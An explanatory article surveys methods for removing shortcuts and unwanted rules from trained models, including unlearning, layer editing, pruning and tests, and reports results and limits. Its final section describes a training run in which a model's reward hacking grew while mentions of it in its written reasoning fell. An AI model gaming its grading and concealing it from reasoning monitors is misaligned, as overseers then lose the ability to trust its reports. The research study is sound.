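Applying a correction selectively avoids most of the damage, but the correction can't help when it isn't triggered. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, VGG-16 classified only 20.1% of them correctly. P-ClArC raised accuracy to 56.8%. R-ClArC raised it to 47.7% with the class condition, but to only 27.6% with the detector.

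Their results were less encouraging for a planted trigger, a green box in some computer-generated pictures of birds. The researchers had changed the labels of those pictures. In ResNet-18, R-ClArC with a detector raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while lowering accuracy on clean pictures by only about one percentage point. In the other two networks, no version of the correction removed the trigger. Suppressing one direction may not be enough if the network also represents the feature elsewhere.

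For a table, the condition can be exact. The factory knows which parts come from supplier B, so it needs no detector.

### Five methods with eight examples

Most of these results come from the groups that developed the methods, often with plenty of data. In their reproducibility study of April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with Group DRO, which trains hardest on the worst group, Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced data, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which adds altered images that a teacher has labeled. They deliberately made data scarce, as in many medical settings. They used five image datasets:

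- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square determines the class, and the brightness of the background is misleading.
- **Smiling:** the task is to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, and the misleading feature is how opaque an added watermark is.
- **Blond:** this is the CelebA blond-hair task, with gender as the misleading feature.
- **Camelyon17:** the task is to find breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
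- **Follicles:** this is the set of rat ovary images in which size is misleading.

The first four come in two versions. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matches the class in 98% of each class's images, which leaves two minority groups. In the asymmetric version, one class is evenly split and only the other has a minority group. Each version has 800 training and 200 validation images, so a minority group has eight training and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

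Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 per version and applied every method to that network. The table gives average group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent. Methods that need group labels were given the true labels.

| | Uncorrected | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
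| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
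| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

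Average group accuracy, averaged over the nine versions, was 64.7% without correction, 68.8% with Deep Feature Reweighting, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD. CFKD scored highest in six versions. On the symmetric smiling task, it raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6%, while Deep Feature Reweighting reached 57.5%.

The exception is the asymmetric tumour dataset, where CFKD did not improve average group accuracy and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images but couldn't find the cause, because judging such images takes a pathologist. RR-ClArC also failed on average group accuracy, while the three simpler methods each gained about six points.

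The ranking favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which is far more information than eight examples per minority group, and Bender led CFKD's development. Deep Feature Reweighting lacked the held-out data it is designed for. Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 images from the original training set, and in most cases the network already classified all of them correctly, so the layer hardly changed. The method came second on Follicles, where it had 372 images and the network classified 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO also started from the already trained, biased network, although developers normally use it to train a new one.

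### Group labels and the choice of model

All the methods except CFKD need labels showing which images have the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine versions, even after extensive tuning. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot.

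Some clusters reflected a feature other than the shortcut under study. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, and on the blond-hair task it often grouped faces by background colour. These features may also be real shortcuts. On the symmetric smiling task, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group of the non-smiling class, and only 20% of them had the correct watermark label.

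The table compares average group accuracy with true labels (first) and with SpRAy's labels (second).

| Average group accuracy (%) | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
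| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Worse labels usually meant worse results, but not always. RR-ClArC gained seven points on symmetric Squares, where SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, so the difference must come mostly from chance. Much of that chance comes from the developer's choice among candidate models, because with two validation images in a minority group, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

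This affects P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because they have many settings to search. The developer has to choose the layer, how to compute the direction and, for RR-ClArC, a penalty strength that ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. On the asymmetric blond-hair task, P-ClArC had the best validation accuracy when applied at the first layer but the best test accuracy at the sixth. On the symmetric smiling task with SpRAy's labels, the search for RR-ClArC produced a model that nearly matched the best result with true labels, but Delzer and Bender selected by validation accuracy and chose one that scored 57.0%.

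P-ClArC is at least quick to try, since its fine-tuning typically took one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the data, and CFKD required the most computation. A company with so few examples of the rare groups may gain more from collecting additional validation images than from trying a more elaborate method.

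## Correcting a model when the training data are missing

Many of the corrections described so far need the original training data, which a company may not have. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider companies that use a model trained by someone else, on data that are unavailable or too large to characterise fully. In *Probing then Editing*, Chen and colleagues point to data silos and privacy rules in industry. Partner companies may train a shared model without exchanging records, which is the setting for federated unlearning. A company may also have deleted its records when a retention period ended, and a new production line has hardly any records.

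### What the forget set leaves open

Retain-free unlearning uses the trained model and the forget set but no other training data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that it can't always reproduce the model that retraining would give. Suppose a model raises an alarm at the lowest vibration level at which a machine has ever failed. One plant recorded failures at levels 5 and 6 and another at levels 5 and 9, so both models have a threshold of 5. If both plants delete the failure at level 5, retraining gives thresholds of 6 and 9. A method that receives only the old threshold and the deleted reading gets the same input from both plants, so it can't give the right threshold for both.

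The supplier rule has the same problem. The factory's model contains only the rate of 30%, which fits both 300 defects among 1,000 parts and 3,000 among 10,000. Deleting 286 defective parts lowers the predicted risk to 2% in the first case but only to 27.9% in the second. If the factory had stored the number of parts with the model, it could calculate the correct risk. For threshold models, Radić and colleagues show that supporting up to $m$ deletions can require storage proportional to $m$, whereas ordinary training keeps one boundary point. A company that buys a model could therefore ask the seller for such records.

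The proof is about matching a retrained model, and an expert may not need that match. The engineer already knows that supplier B's risk should be 2% and can use this knowledge in place of the missing data. It is harder to leave the model's other predictions unchanged without a retain set to check them on.

### Rewriting a layer from one example

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, can correct an image classifier with a single pair of images. Their method makes a network treat one concept as another, such as a snow-covered road as an ordinary road. It regards a layer as a memory that turns an incoming vector, the key, into an outgoing vector, the value:

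1. The user takes a photograph of a vehicle on a road, marks the road, and pastes snow over it in a copy.
2. The network processes both images. The keys $k^*$ are the activations that enter the chosen layer where the copy shows snow. The values $v^*$ are the activations that leave the layer at the same places in the original.
3. An optimiser changes the layer's weights $W$ so that the snow keys produce the road values.

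Writing $f$ for the layer and $S$ for the marked places, the third step solves

$$\min_{\Lambda}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\big\|v^*_{ij}-f(k^*_{ij};W')\big\| \quad\text{with}\quad W' = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the snow keys, $C$ is the sum of $k k^{\top}$ over the keys of other concepts, and $\Lambda$ is the vector to find. In a linear layer, the edit changes the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the number $d^{\top}C^{-1}k$. The inverse of $C$ keeps this number small when $k$ lies in a direction common among the keys of other concepts, which protects the rest of the model.

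In the factory, the edit could make the model treat supplier B as if it were another supplier. Overlay does the same by changing the input, but the edit also removes the old rule from the model.

For the snow test, Santurkar and colleagues edited an ImageNet network using one altered picture of a police van. The edit significantly reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. Some classes, such as skis, normally appear with snow, so the edit could have made the network less accurate on them. On the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct predictions.

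Another test used CLIP, a model that links images and text. CLIP classified household objects as iPods when someone attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to them. An edit that mapped the word to a blank area removed all of these errors. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of them, but this could teach the model to link the word to the object in the training picture, or make it worse at recognising real iPods.

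Santurkar and colleagues then generated many more test cases by automatically changing the texture of objects and backgrounds, such as making wheels wooden. Editing the model with three examples from one class often corrected more than 20% of the errors that the new texture caused in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

The method needs somewhat more data than the single pair. The matrix $C$ has to come from other images, unless the supplier provides it. In the large tests, Santurkar and colleagues also used 30% of the altered images outside the edited class to choose settings, including which layer to edit. They reused settings from those tests for the snow and iPod tests. An expert also has to know which concept is wrong and what should replace it.

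### Correcting a detector through its stored examples

Some inspection systems store what they have learned in a form that people can edit. PatchCore, a visual defect detector, stores features from images of normal parts in a memory bank and flags anything too far from them. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) let quality engineers correct the bank directly. They did this because the people who can retrain a model are rarely those who see its errors, so a correction in regulated manufacturing can take weeks or months.

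The detector divides an image $x$ into 784 overlapping patches and describes each with 1,536 numbers from a fixed network. The image's anomaly score is

$$s(x)=\max_{p\in P(x)}\;\frac{1}{9}\sum_{m\in \mathcal{N}_9(p)}\|p-m\|$$

where $P(x)$ is the set of patches and $\mathcal{N}_9(p)$ contains the nine bank entries closest to patch $p$. One unusual patch is enough to flag an image. When the detector flags a sound part, the engineer marks it "normal" and the system adds its patches to the bank. A novelty gate admits only patches whose distance to the nearest entry exceeds a threshold, the median distance for patches from known normal images. When the detector misses a defect, the system instead removes the five entries closest to the defective image's most isolated patch.

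Abbas and colleagues tested this on all 15 product categories of MVTec AD, a standard inspection dataset. They split each category's test images 20 times into a pool for corrections and a held-out set for measurement. The table shows how well the anomaly score separates defective from sound items in the held-out images, as measured by AUC. It includes the four categories that gained most with a full bank and two difficult ones.

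| AUC before and after correction | Full bank | Bank from ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 → 0.927 | 0.732 → 0.904 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 → 0.989 | 0.677 → 0.927 |
| Zipper | 0.877 → 0.928 | 0.750 → 0.864 |
| Screw | 0.870 → 0.918 | 0.467 → 0.671 |
| Capsule | 0.940 → 0.943 | 0.560 → 0.699 |
| Grid | 0.866 → 0.835 | 0.681 → 0.719 |

With a bank built from only ten images, corrections significantly improved 12 of the 15 categories and significantly harmed none. In categories with a meaningful gap to the full, uncorrected bank, corrections closed a median of 66% of that gap. With a full bank, corrections helped only categories where the bank covered normal appearance poorly. Without the gate, the toothbrush category reached 0.972, but four other categories became significantly worse, compared with only the grid category when the gate was used.

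A toothbrush session took only about 13 reviews, or 13 minutes at one image per minute. Without the gate, reviewing errors raised the AUC to 0.972, while labeling the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to only 0.901. Reviewing the most uncertain errors first was not significantly better than reviewing errors in random order.

All of the toothbrush gain came from adding normal examples. Removing entries after missed defects left the AUC slightly lower, at 0.814, and the removed entries often hadn't determined the score. In a smaller test, Abbas and colleagues removed the entries that had determined it, and the AUC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55. A missed defect scores low because it resembles normal parts, so deleting the nearby entries makes normal parts look unusual too. A second bank of known defects also failed, lowering the AUC for screws by 0.299.

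This asymmetry limits what the method can unlearn. It can correct a detector that rejects a harmless new finish, but if a formerly acceptable finish now counts as a defect, the factory has to remove normal examples. Abbas and colleagues didn't test removing every entry from a discontinued design, which might work better than removing five at a time. Their results show that the method can fill gaps in a bank, but because MVTec AD contains no change over time, they don't show whether it can keep up with a changing product.

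The simulated engineers' corrections came from the dataset's correct labels. A real engineer who marked a defect as normal could add up to 784 defective patches to a bank that starts with 78. The factory also needs some parts it knows are sound to set the gate and the alarm threshold, and it has to check the results on images the engineer never corrected. In every category where correction failed, accuracy on the review pool still rose because the bank contained patches from the pool's images.

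### Approved explanations can hide a flaw

Classifier editing and memory bank correction start from a known mistake, but a company that buys a model may not know of any. Suppose many of the supplier's horse photographs had a copyright tag, and the model learned "if there is a tag, predict horse". The model classifies the buyer's untagged photographs correctly, and attribution maps highlight the horses, so an expert approves both the predictions and the explanations. However, the model will still classify a tagged photograph of a cat as a horse.

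Linhardt and colleagues conclude that a user's approval of explanations doesn't guarantee that a model is free of unwanted rules. Each explanation describes one prediction, and the images that would expose an unwanted rule may be missing. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays. A hospital that tested the detector only on its own X-rays could easily overlook this. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports that its researchers found hidden flaws in CLIP, which overemphasises features such as text and faces, and that they could remove some of these flaws from the model itself.

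Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), the method that Linhardt and colleagues propose, weakens whatever the model didn't use on approved samples. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each neuron by a factor $c_i$ that minimises

$$(c_i-1)^2\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda c_i^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the average squared activation on the approved samples. The first term preserves the neuron's contribution to the approved explanations, and the second reduces the model's sensitivity to the neuron. The explanations themselves drop out of this formula, so they matter only for deciding which samples to approve.

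Suppose the factory's approved samples include no parts from supplier B, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The input for supplier B is then always 0, so its factor is 0, and EGEM removes the supplier rule without anyone having to identify it. An input that is 1 for half the samples keeps 98% of its strength. But if only one sample in 200 has a crack, the crack input keeps just 33%, because EGEM can't distinguish a rare and important feature from a misleading one.

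A neuron may also contribute to both a valid rule and an unwanted one. The variant PCA-EGEM therefore applies the factors to principal components, the directions in which activations on the approved samples vary most. It chooses the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on the available data by no more than a set amount, 5% in most of the experiments. The buyer can only guess the right limit, because they have no samples with the hidden feature.

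Linhardt and colleagues gave the methods up to 700 clean images per class, then tested the models on images that all contained the misleading feature. On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, the original model lost about 30% of its accuracy, while the pruned models lost almost none. On skin lesions with coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on the altered images by more than ten points. Further training on clean images left that accuracy almost unchanged, so a model can keep relying on a feature even after training on data that lack it. On a task involving mountain bikes with a grey frame around the picture, no method helped.

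The clearest result comes from an experiment on film reviews. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews, and a language model learned to associate it with positive reviews. The model's accuracy was 92.4% on ordinary reviews but 50% when every review ended with the sentence. After pruning with PCA-EGEM, which used 2,000 reviews, its accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% when every review ended with the sentence.

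Pruning can also remove useful evidence. A model for recognising blond hair had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and PCA-EGEM reduced this effect using 200 approved photographs per class. The model then recognised more of the blond men, but fewer of the blond people in hats or blurred photographs, where the hair is hard to see and weaker clues may be the only evidence available.

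### Probing then Editing

*Probing then Editing* (PTE), which appeared in November 2025, needs every available sample of the class the model should forget, but none from the other classes. Chen and colleagues designed it for industrial sensor data, where a typical use is making a model forget discontinued failure types.

The method first looks for the boundary around the unwanted class. For each sample $x$ with label $y$, it finds a small disturbance $\delta$ that makes the original model $f_{w_0}$ as wrong as possible:

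$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{w_0}(x+\delta),y\big)$$

No single measurement in $x$ may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The search repeatedly moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and cuts it back whenever it exceeds this limit. If the model now predicts another class, PTE keeps the disturbed sample as a probe and uses that class as its new label, $y_{\text{edit}}$. For example, a recording of an old bearing fault might become a probe labeled "outer ring fault".

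PTE then alternates between two kinds of training step. The push step trains the model to predict $y_{\text{edit}}$ for the probes, which breaks up the region belonging to the old class. The pull step protects the other classes. It takes the original model's probabilities for an undisturbed sample $x$, sets the old class $u$ to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_{j\ne u}p_j}\;\text{ for } k\ne u,\qquad \tilde p_u=0,\qquad L_{\text{pull}}=T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\big\|\,\text{softmax}(f_w(x)/T)\big)$$

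KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the target $\tilde p$. The temperature $T$ softens both sets of probabilities, so that small differences between unlikely classes still count. If the original model gave 90% to the old fault, 8% to an outer ring fault and 2% to normal operation, the target is 0%, 80% and 20%. The paper also prints the divergence with its arguments swapped, but that loss would be infinite whenever the new model gave the old class any probability. The version in the paper's algorithm is therefore the one to use.

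Both the push and pull steps matter. On CIFAR-100, the complete method reduced test accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 75.2% on the other classes, compared with 76.7% for a retrained model. Without the pull step, accuracy was 13.0% on the forgotten class and 66.8% on the others. When all the push steps came before the pull steps, accuracy on the other classes fell to 59.8%.

The industrial tests used two datasets of bearing vibration recordings. CWRU has ten classes and SCUT-FD has seven, covering faults of different sizes and positions. The table shows test accuracy on the forgotten class, then on the others. DELETE, Bad Teacher and Boundary Shrink are competing methods.

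| Test accuracy (%), forgotten class / others | CWRU | SCUT-FD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 80.8 |
| Retrained without the class | 0 / 92.5 | 0 / 80.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.3 / 75.3 | 3.0 / 73.6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 6.6 / 84.0 | 1.9 / 71.5 |
| Bad Teacher | 17.5 / 88.2 | 3.5 / 73.9 |
| DELETE | 1.1 / 94.2 | 1.0 / 76.7 |
| PTE | 0 / 92.0 | 0 / 78.9 |

On both datasets, PTE's results are close to those of retraining. Chen and colleagues say it beats the competing methods on every measure, but DELETE was more accurate on the remaining classes in CWRU.

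The comparison omits a simple alternative, in which a company removes the old fault from the model's possible answers and uses its next choice instead. This requires no data or training, and accuracy on the forgotten class drops to zero. Accuracy on the other classes can't fall, because the only predictions that change are those that wrongly named the old fault. It would therefore stay at 92.1% or higher on CWRU and 80.8% or higher on SCUT-FD, at least as good as PTE. The weights would still contain information about the old class, which matters for privacy but less for correcting predictions.

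### When a discontinued fault returns

PTE forgets a whole class, whereas an unwanted rule usually affects only part of one. In the factory, where the classes are "defective" and "sound", forgetting "defective" would leave a model that accepts every part. Limiting the forget set to supplier B's 300 defective parts wouldn't solve this, because with two classes the pull target is always 100% "sound". PTE would then teach the model that cracked parts from supplier B are sound, as relabeling does.

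Forgetting a class is risky even when the fault has been discontinued. If a bearing fault returns because someone installs a spare part from storage, the corrected model can't identify it. In the example above, the pull step trains the model to favour an outer ring fault, so a technician may replace the wrong component. The model could even classify the fault as normal operation. Chen and colleagues define successful forgetting partly by low confidence, spread evenly over the remaining classes, but their push step trains the model to be confident in a specific wrong class. They report accuracy and a test for traces of the forgotten data, but not the model's confidence when the old fault appears.

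The paper's description of the SCUT-FD data gives the normal condition as its example of a class to forget. A model that has forgotten this class has to report a fault in every healthy bearing, yet it counts as a success by the measures in the table, which shows the difference between forgetting and correcting. For a discontinued fault, a maintenance company may do better to keep the class and change what happens after the prediction, for example by asking a technician to check.

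### Editing a single weight

A misleading feature isn't normally a class, but a developer can treat it as one. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, make a copy of the model and train only its last layer to recognise the feature, such as a water background. They then score each connection in that layer by its activations and gradients, to find the one most important and most specific to the feature. In the original model, they change the corresponding weight $w_j$ to

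$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\|w\|^2-w_j^2+1}{w_j}\right)+(1-r)\,w_j$$

where $w$ contains all the weights leading to the affected class and $r$ sets the strength of the edit, from 0 to 1. At full strength, the new decision boundary is at right angles to the old one. This doesn't set the weight to zero but reverses its sign, so a feature that counted for a class now counts against it.

In the factory, the correction at full strength would change supplier B's weight from 3.04 to −0.33 and lower the predicted risk to 1.4%, below that of the other suppliers. With $r = 0.90$, the weight is zero and the risk is 2%. The engineer could also set the risk to 5% with $r = 0.62$, which projecting out a concept direction doesn't allow.

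Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift. The Waterbirds and MetaShift results match or beat every method in the comparison. The edit is less suitable for features that overlap with others. In a test that removed single digits from a model that classifies numbers as odd or even, the edit couldn't fully remove the digit 3, probably because 3 shares features with 8.

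Hakemi and colleagues say that their method doesn't need the original training data, since any images that show the feature can train the copy. But it can need many images. They used 749 for MetaShift, 16,788 for Waterbirds and 202,599 for CelebA. The last figure is the entire CelebA dataset, so that test doesn't reflect the situation of a company without the data. The best strength also varied widely, from 2% or less on MetaShift to about 65% on CelebA. The researchers find this strength by tracking accuracy on each group, so a company needs labeled samples from those groups even though it changes only one number in the model.

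## Testing whether the rule is gone

After a correction, a developer usually has two scores available, accuracy on held-out data and similarity to a retrained model. Both can be higher for a model that still follows the rule than for one that does not.

### Two scores that can favour the wrong model

An unwanted rule can improve a model's score on held-out data from the same period as the training data, as the asthma rule did. Suppose the factory kept a validation set with the same proportions as its old training data, and used it to compare the original model with a corrected one that predicts a 2% risk for every part.

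| Average loss (lower is better) | Old validation data | Parts made after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Corrected model | 0.207 | 0.098 |

The correction looks like a mistake when judged on the old data. Plain accuracy isn't a safe substitute, because the corrected model accepts every part, which means it classifies 98% of new parts correctly but finds no defects.

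Newer data may not help with a spurious correlation either, because the correlation can persist. On data with the same proportions as Waterbirds, a model that looks only at the background has higher overall accuracy than one that recognises 90% of the birds in every group, which is why many of the studies above report worst-group accuracy.

Privacy research usually judges unlearning by how similar the resulting model is to one retrained without the deleted data. A common check is membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given sample was in the training data. A model can pass that check and still follow the rule, and so can the retrained model. For example, a model retrained without 200 of supplier B's 300 defective parts still predicts a 12.5% risk. An unlearning method that lowered the risk to 2% would score worse on similarity than one that matched the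 retrained model exactly.

The retrained model used as the reference also depends on which examples are in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues give the example of removing Spiderman from an image generator. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and either keep or delete photographs of people in Halloween costumes. These choices produce different retrained models, and the method doesn't determine which is right. For a learned rule, it is better to compare the model's answers with the correct answers in the cases the rule covers.

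### Four tests and the data they need

| Test | What to measure | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour has changed where the rule applied | Predictions for covered cases, compared with true outcomes | Labeled cases from after the change, or cases that go against the correlation |
| Behaviour is the same elsewhere | How often the original and corrected models disagree, and which is right | Many ordinary samples, with labels for the disagreements, plus rare cases the model must still get right |
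| No proxy has taken over | Differences in error rates between suppliers, backgrounds or other values of the unwanted feature | Labeled samples with that feature recorded, even if the model no longer receives it |
| The rule doesn't return | The first three tests again, after further training | Data for a realistic update, and ideally a reference model that never followed the rule |

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, list similar requirements for removing dangerous knowledge from language models. Among other things, the removal must hold for other wordings, leave other abilities intact and resist relearning. They have no separate test for proxies but warn that a model may rebuild removed knowledge by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. Several weak proxies can restore a rule in much the same way.

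A small sample can be enough for the first test when the rule was badly wrong. A random sample of 20 new parts from supplier B will contain at most one defect 94% of the time if the true defect rate is now 2%, but less than 1% of the time if the repair failed and the rate is still 30%. Telling a rate of 2% from one of 5% takes several hundred parts.

The second test is most likely to miss errors on rare cases. The factory's old data had 150 cracked parts from supplier B, or 1.5% of all parts. A random test set of 200 parts would contain about three of them, too few to reliably show that a correction had taught the model to accept cracks. So the engineer should collect such cases on purpose and check each one, including those the rule covers.

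### Pairs that differ only in the supplier

For the supplier rule, the most direct check compares identical parts with only the supplier changed:

1. Take a few hundred recorded parts from all suppliers, including unusual ones such as cracked parts. They don't need inspection results, and old records will do.
2. Make two copies of each record. Enter supplier B in one and a comparison supplier A in the other, and leave every other column alone.
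3. Run both copies through the model and compute the difference in predicted risk, $d_i = f(x_i, \text{B}) - f(x_i, \text{A})$.
4. Report the average of $d_i$, its largest values in both directions, and the number of pairs that fall on different sides of the rejection limit.
5. Repeat with other comparison suppliers.

The difference $d_i$ is 28 percentage points in every pair for the original model, with every decision differing, and zero for the corrected model. The sign of $d_i$ shows whether a correction has gone too far. The single-weight edit at full strength would give −0.6 points, so the model would slightly favour supplier B. The largest values matter because opposite errors, such as too much risk for B's cracked parts and too little for its heavy ones, can cancel out in an average.

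The test needs no labels, so the factory can run it before the press makes any new parts. But without labels, it doesn't show whether the predictions are right, and a model that predicted 30% for every supplier would pass. For images, a developer can paste the same bird onto land and onto water, though the edges of the pasted bird may affect the network's output.

A model that never receives the supplier column automatically passes a test that changes only the supplier, even if it has learned to use bay 4 instead. One way to catch this is for the engineer to name the columns that go with the supplier but shouldn't affect quality, and change them together with it. In the bay example, moving a part from another bay to bay 4 raises the predicted risk from 2.2% to 21.0%. This test misses any proxy the engineer hasn't thought of, and changing a real measurement in the same way could produce a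 combination of values that no real part has.

Comparing rejection rates for real parts from different suppliers avoids both problems. Among sound parts made after the repair, the model that uses the bay would reject 95% of supplier B's and 5% of everyone else's. The factory doesn't need to know which proxy the model uses, but it must keep recording the supplier after deleting that column from the model's inputs. A gap in rejection rates doesn't prove that the model uses a proxy, since one supplier's sound parts may be closer to the tolerance limits, so the fairest comparison is between parts with similar measurements.

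### Attribution maps as evidence

An attribution map seems to offer a quicker test, because it marks the parts of an input that the model used. In *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model that had learned to count people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images of a harbour front. The goal was to make it stop counting people, for privacy reasons. They subtracted the people from the labels, then trained one new model from scratch and corrected the old one in four ways, each followed by three passes through the relabeled data.

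They measured the share of each map's total intensity, or heat, that fell inside the boxes around people, and the share inside the boxes around the other objects. The last column divides the first share by the second.

| Model | Average counting error | Heat on people | Heat on other objects | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.04 | 0.40% | 0.39% | 1.02 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.12% | 0.33% | 0.37 |
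| Fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.28% | 0.68% | 0.41 |
| Small weights removed | 0.61 | 0.25% | 0.64% | 0.39 |
| Small weights reset | 0.57 | 0.22% | 0.55% | 0.41 |
| Noise added to weights | 0.59 | 0.20% | 0.76% | 0.26 |

The corrected models have similar counting errors, but the heat maps add some information. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that traces of the old pattern remain, since every corrected model put more heat on people than the retrained one did. But the corrected models also put more heat on everything else they count. The ratio of heat on people to heat on everything else is about the same in three of them as in the retrained model, and much lower in the fourth. There is no agreed way to choose between these readings.

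It is also unclear what heat on a person means. A bicycle often has a rider, so people can still be useful cues for a model that counts only bicycles. Even the retrained model's maps showed significant attention around people in the example images. Nearly all of the heat also falls elsewhere in the image, with less than 1% on either kind of object. Pujol Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how reliable such explanations are.

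The same dataset could be used to test the model's behaviour. Every image has a separate count for each class, so one could compare images with the same numbers of vehicles and bicycles but different numbers of people. If the model's total rises with the number of people, it is still counting some of them, regardless of how the maps look. The maps are more useful for choosing which images to compare.

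### When training acts on the explanation

An explanation becomes weaker evidence once training has acted on it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good grade without doing the task as intended) accidentally acted on this written reasoning.

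Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%, so anyone who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

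Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, and the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

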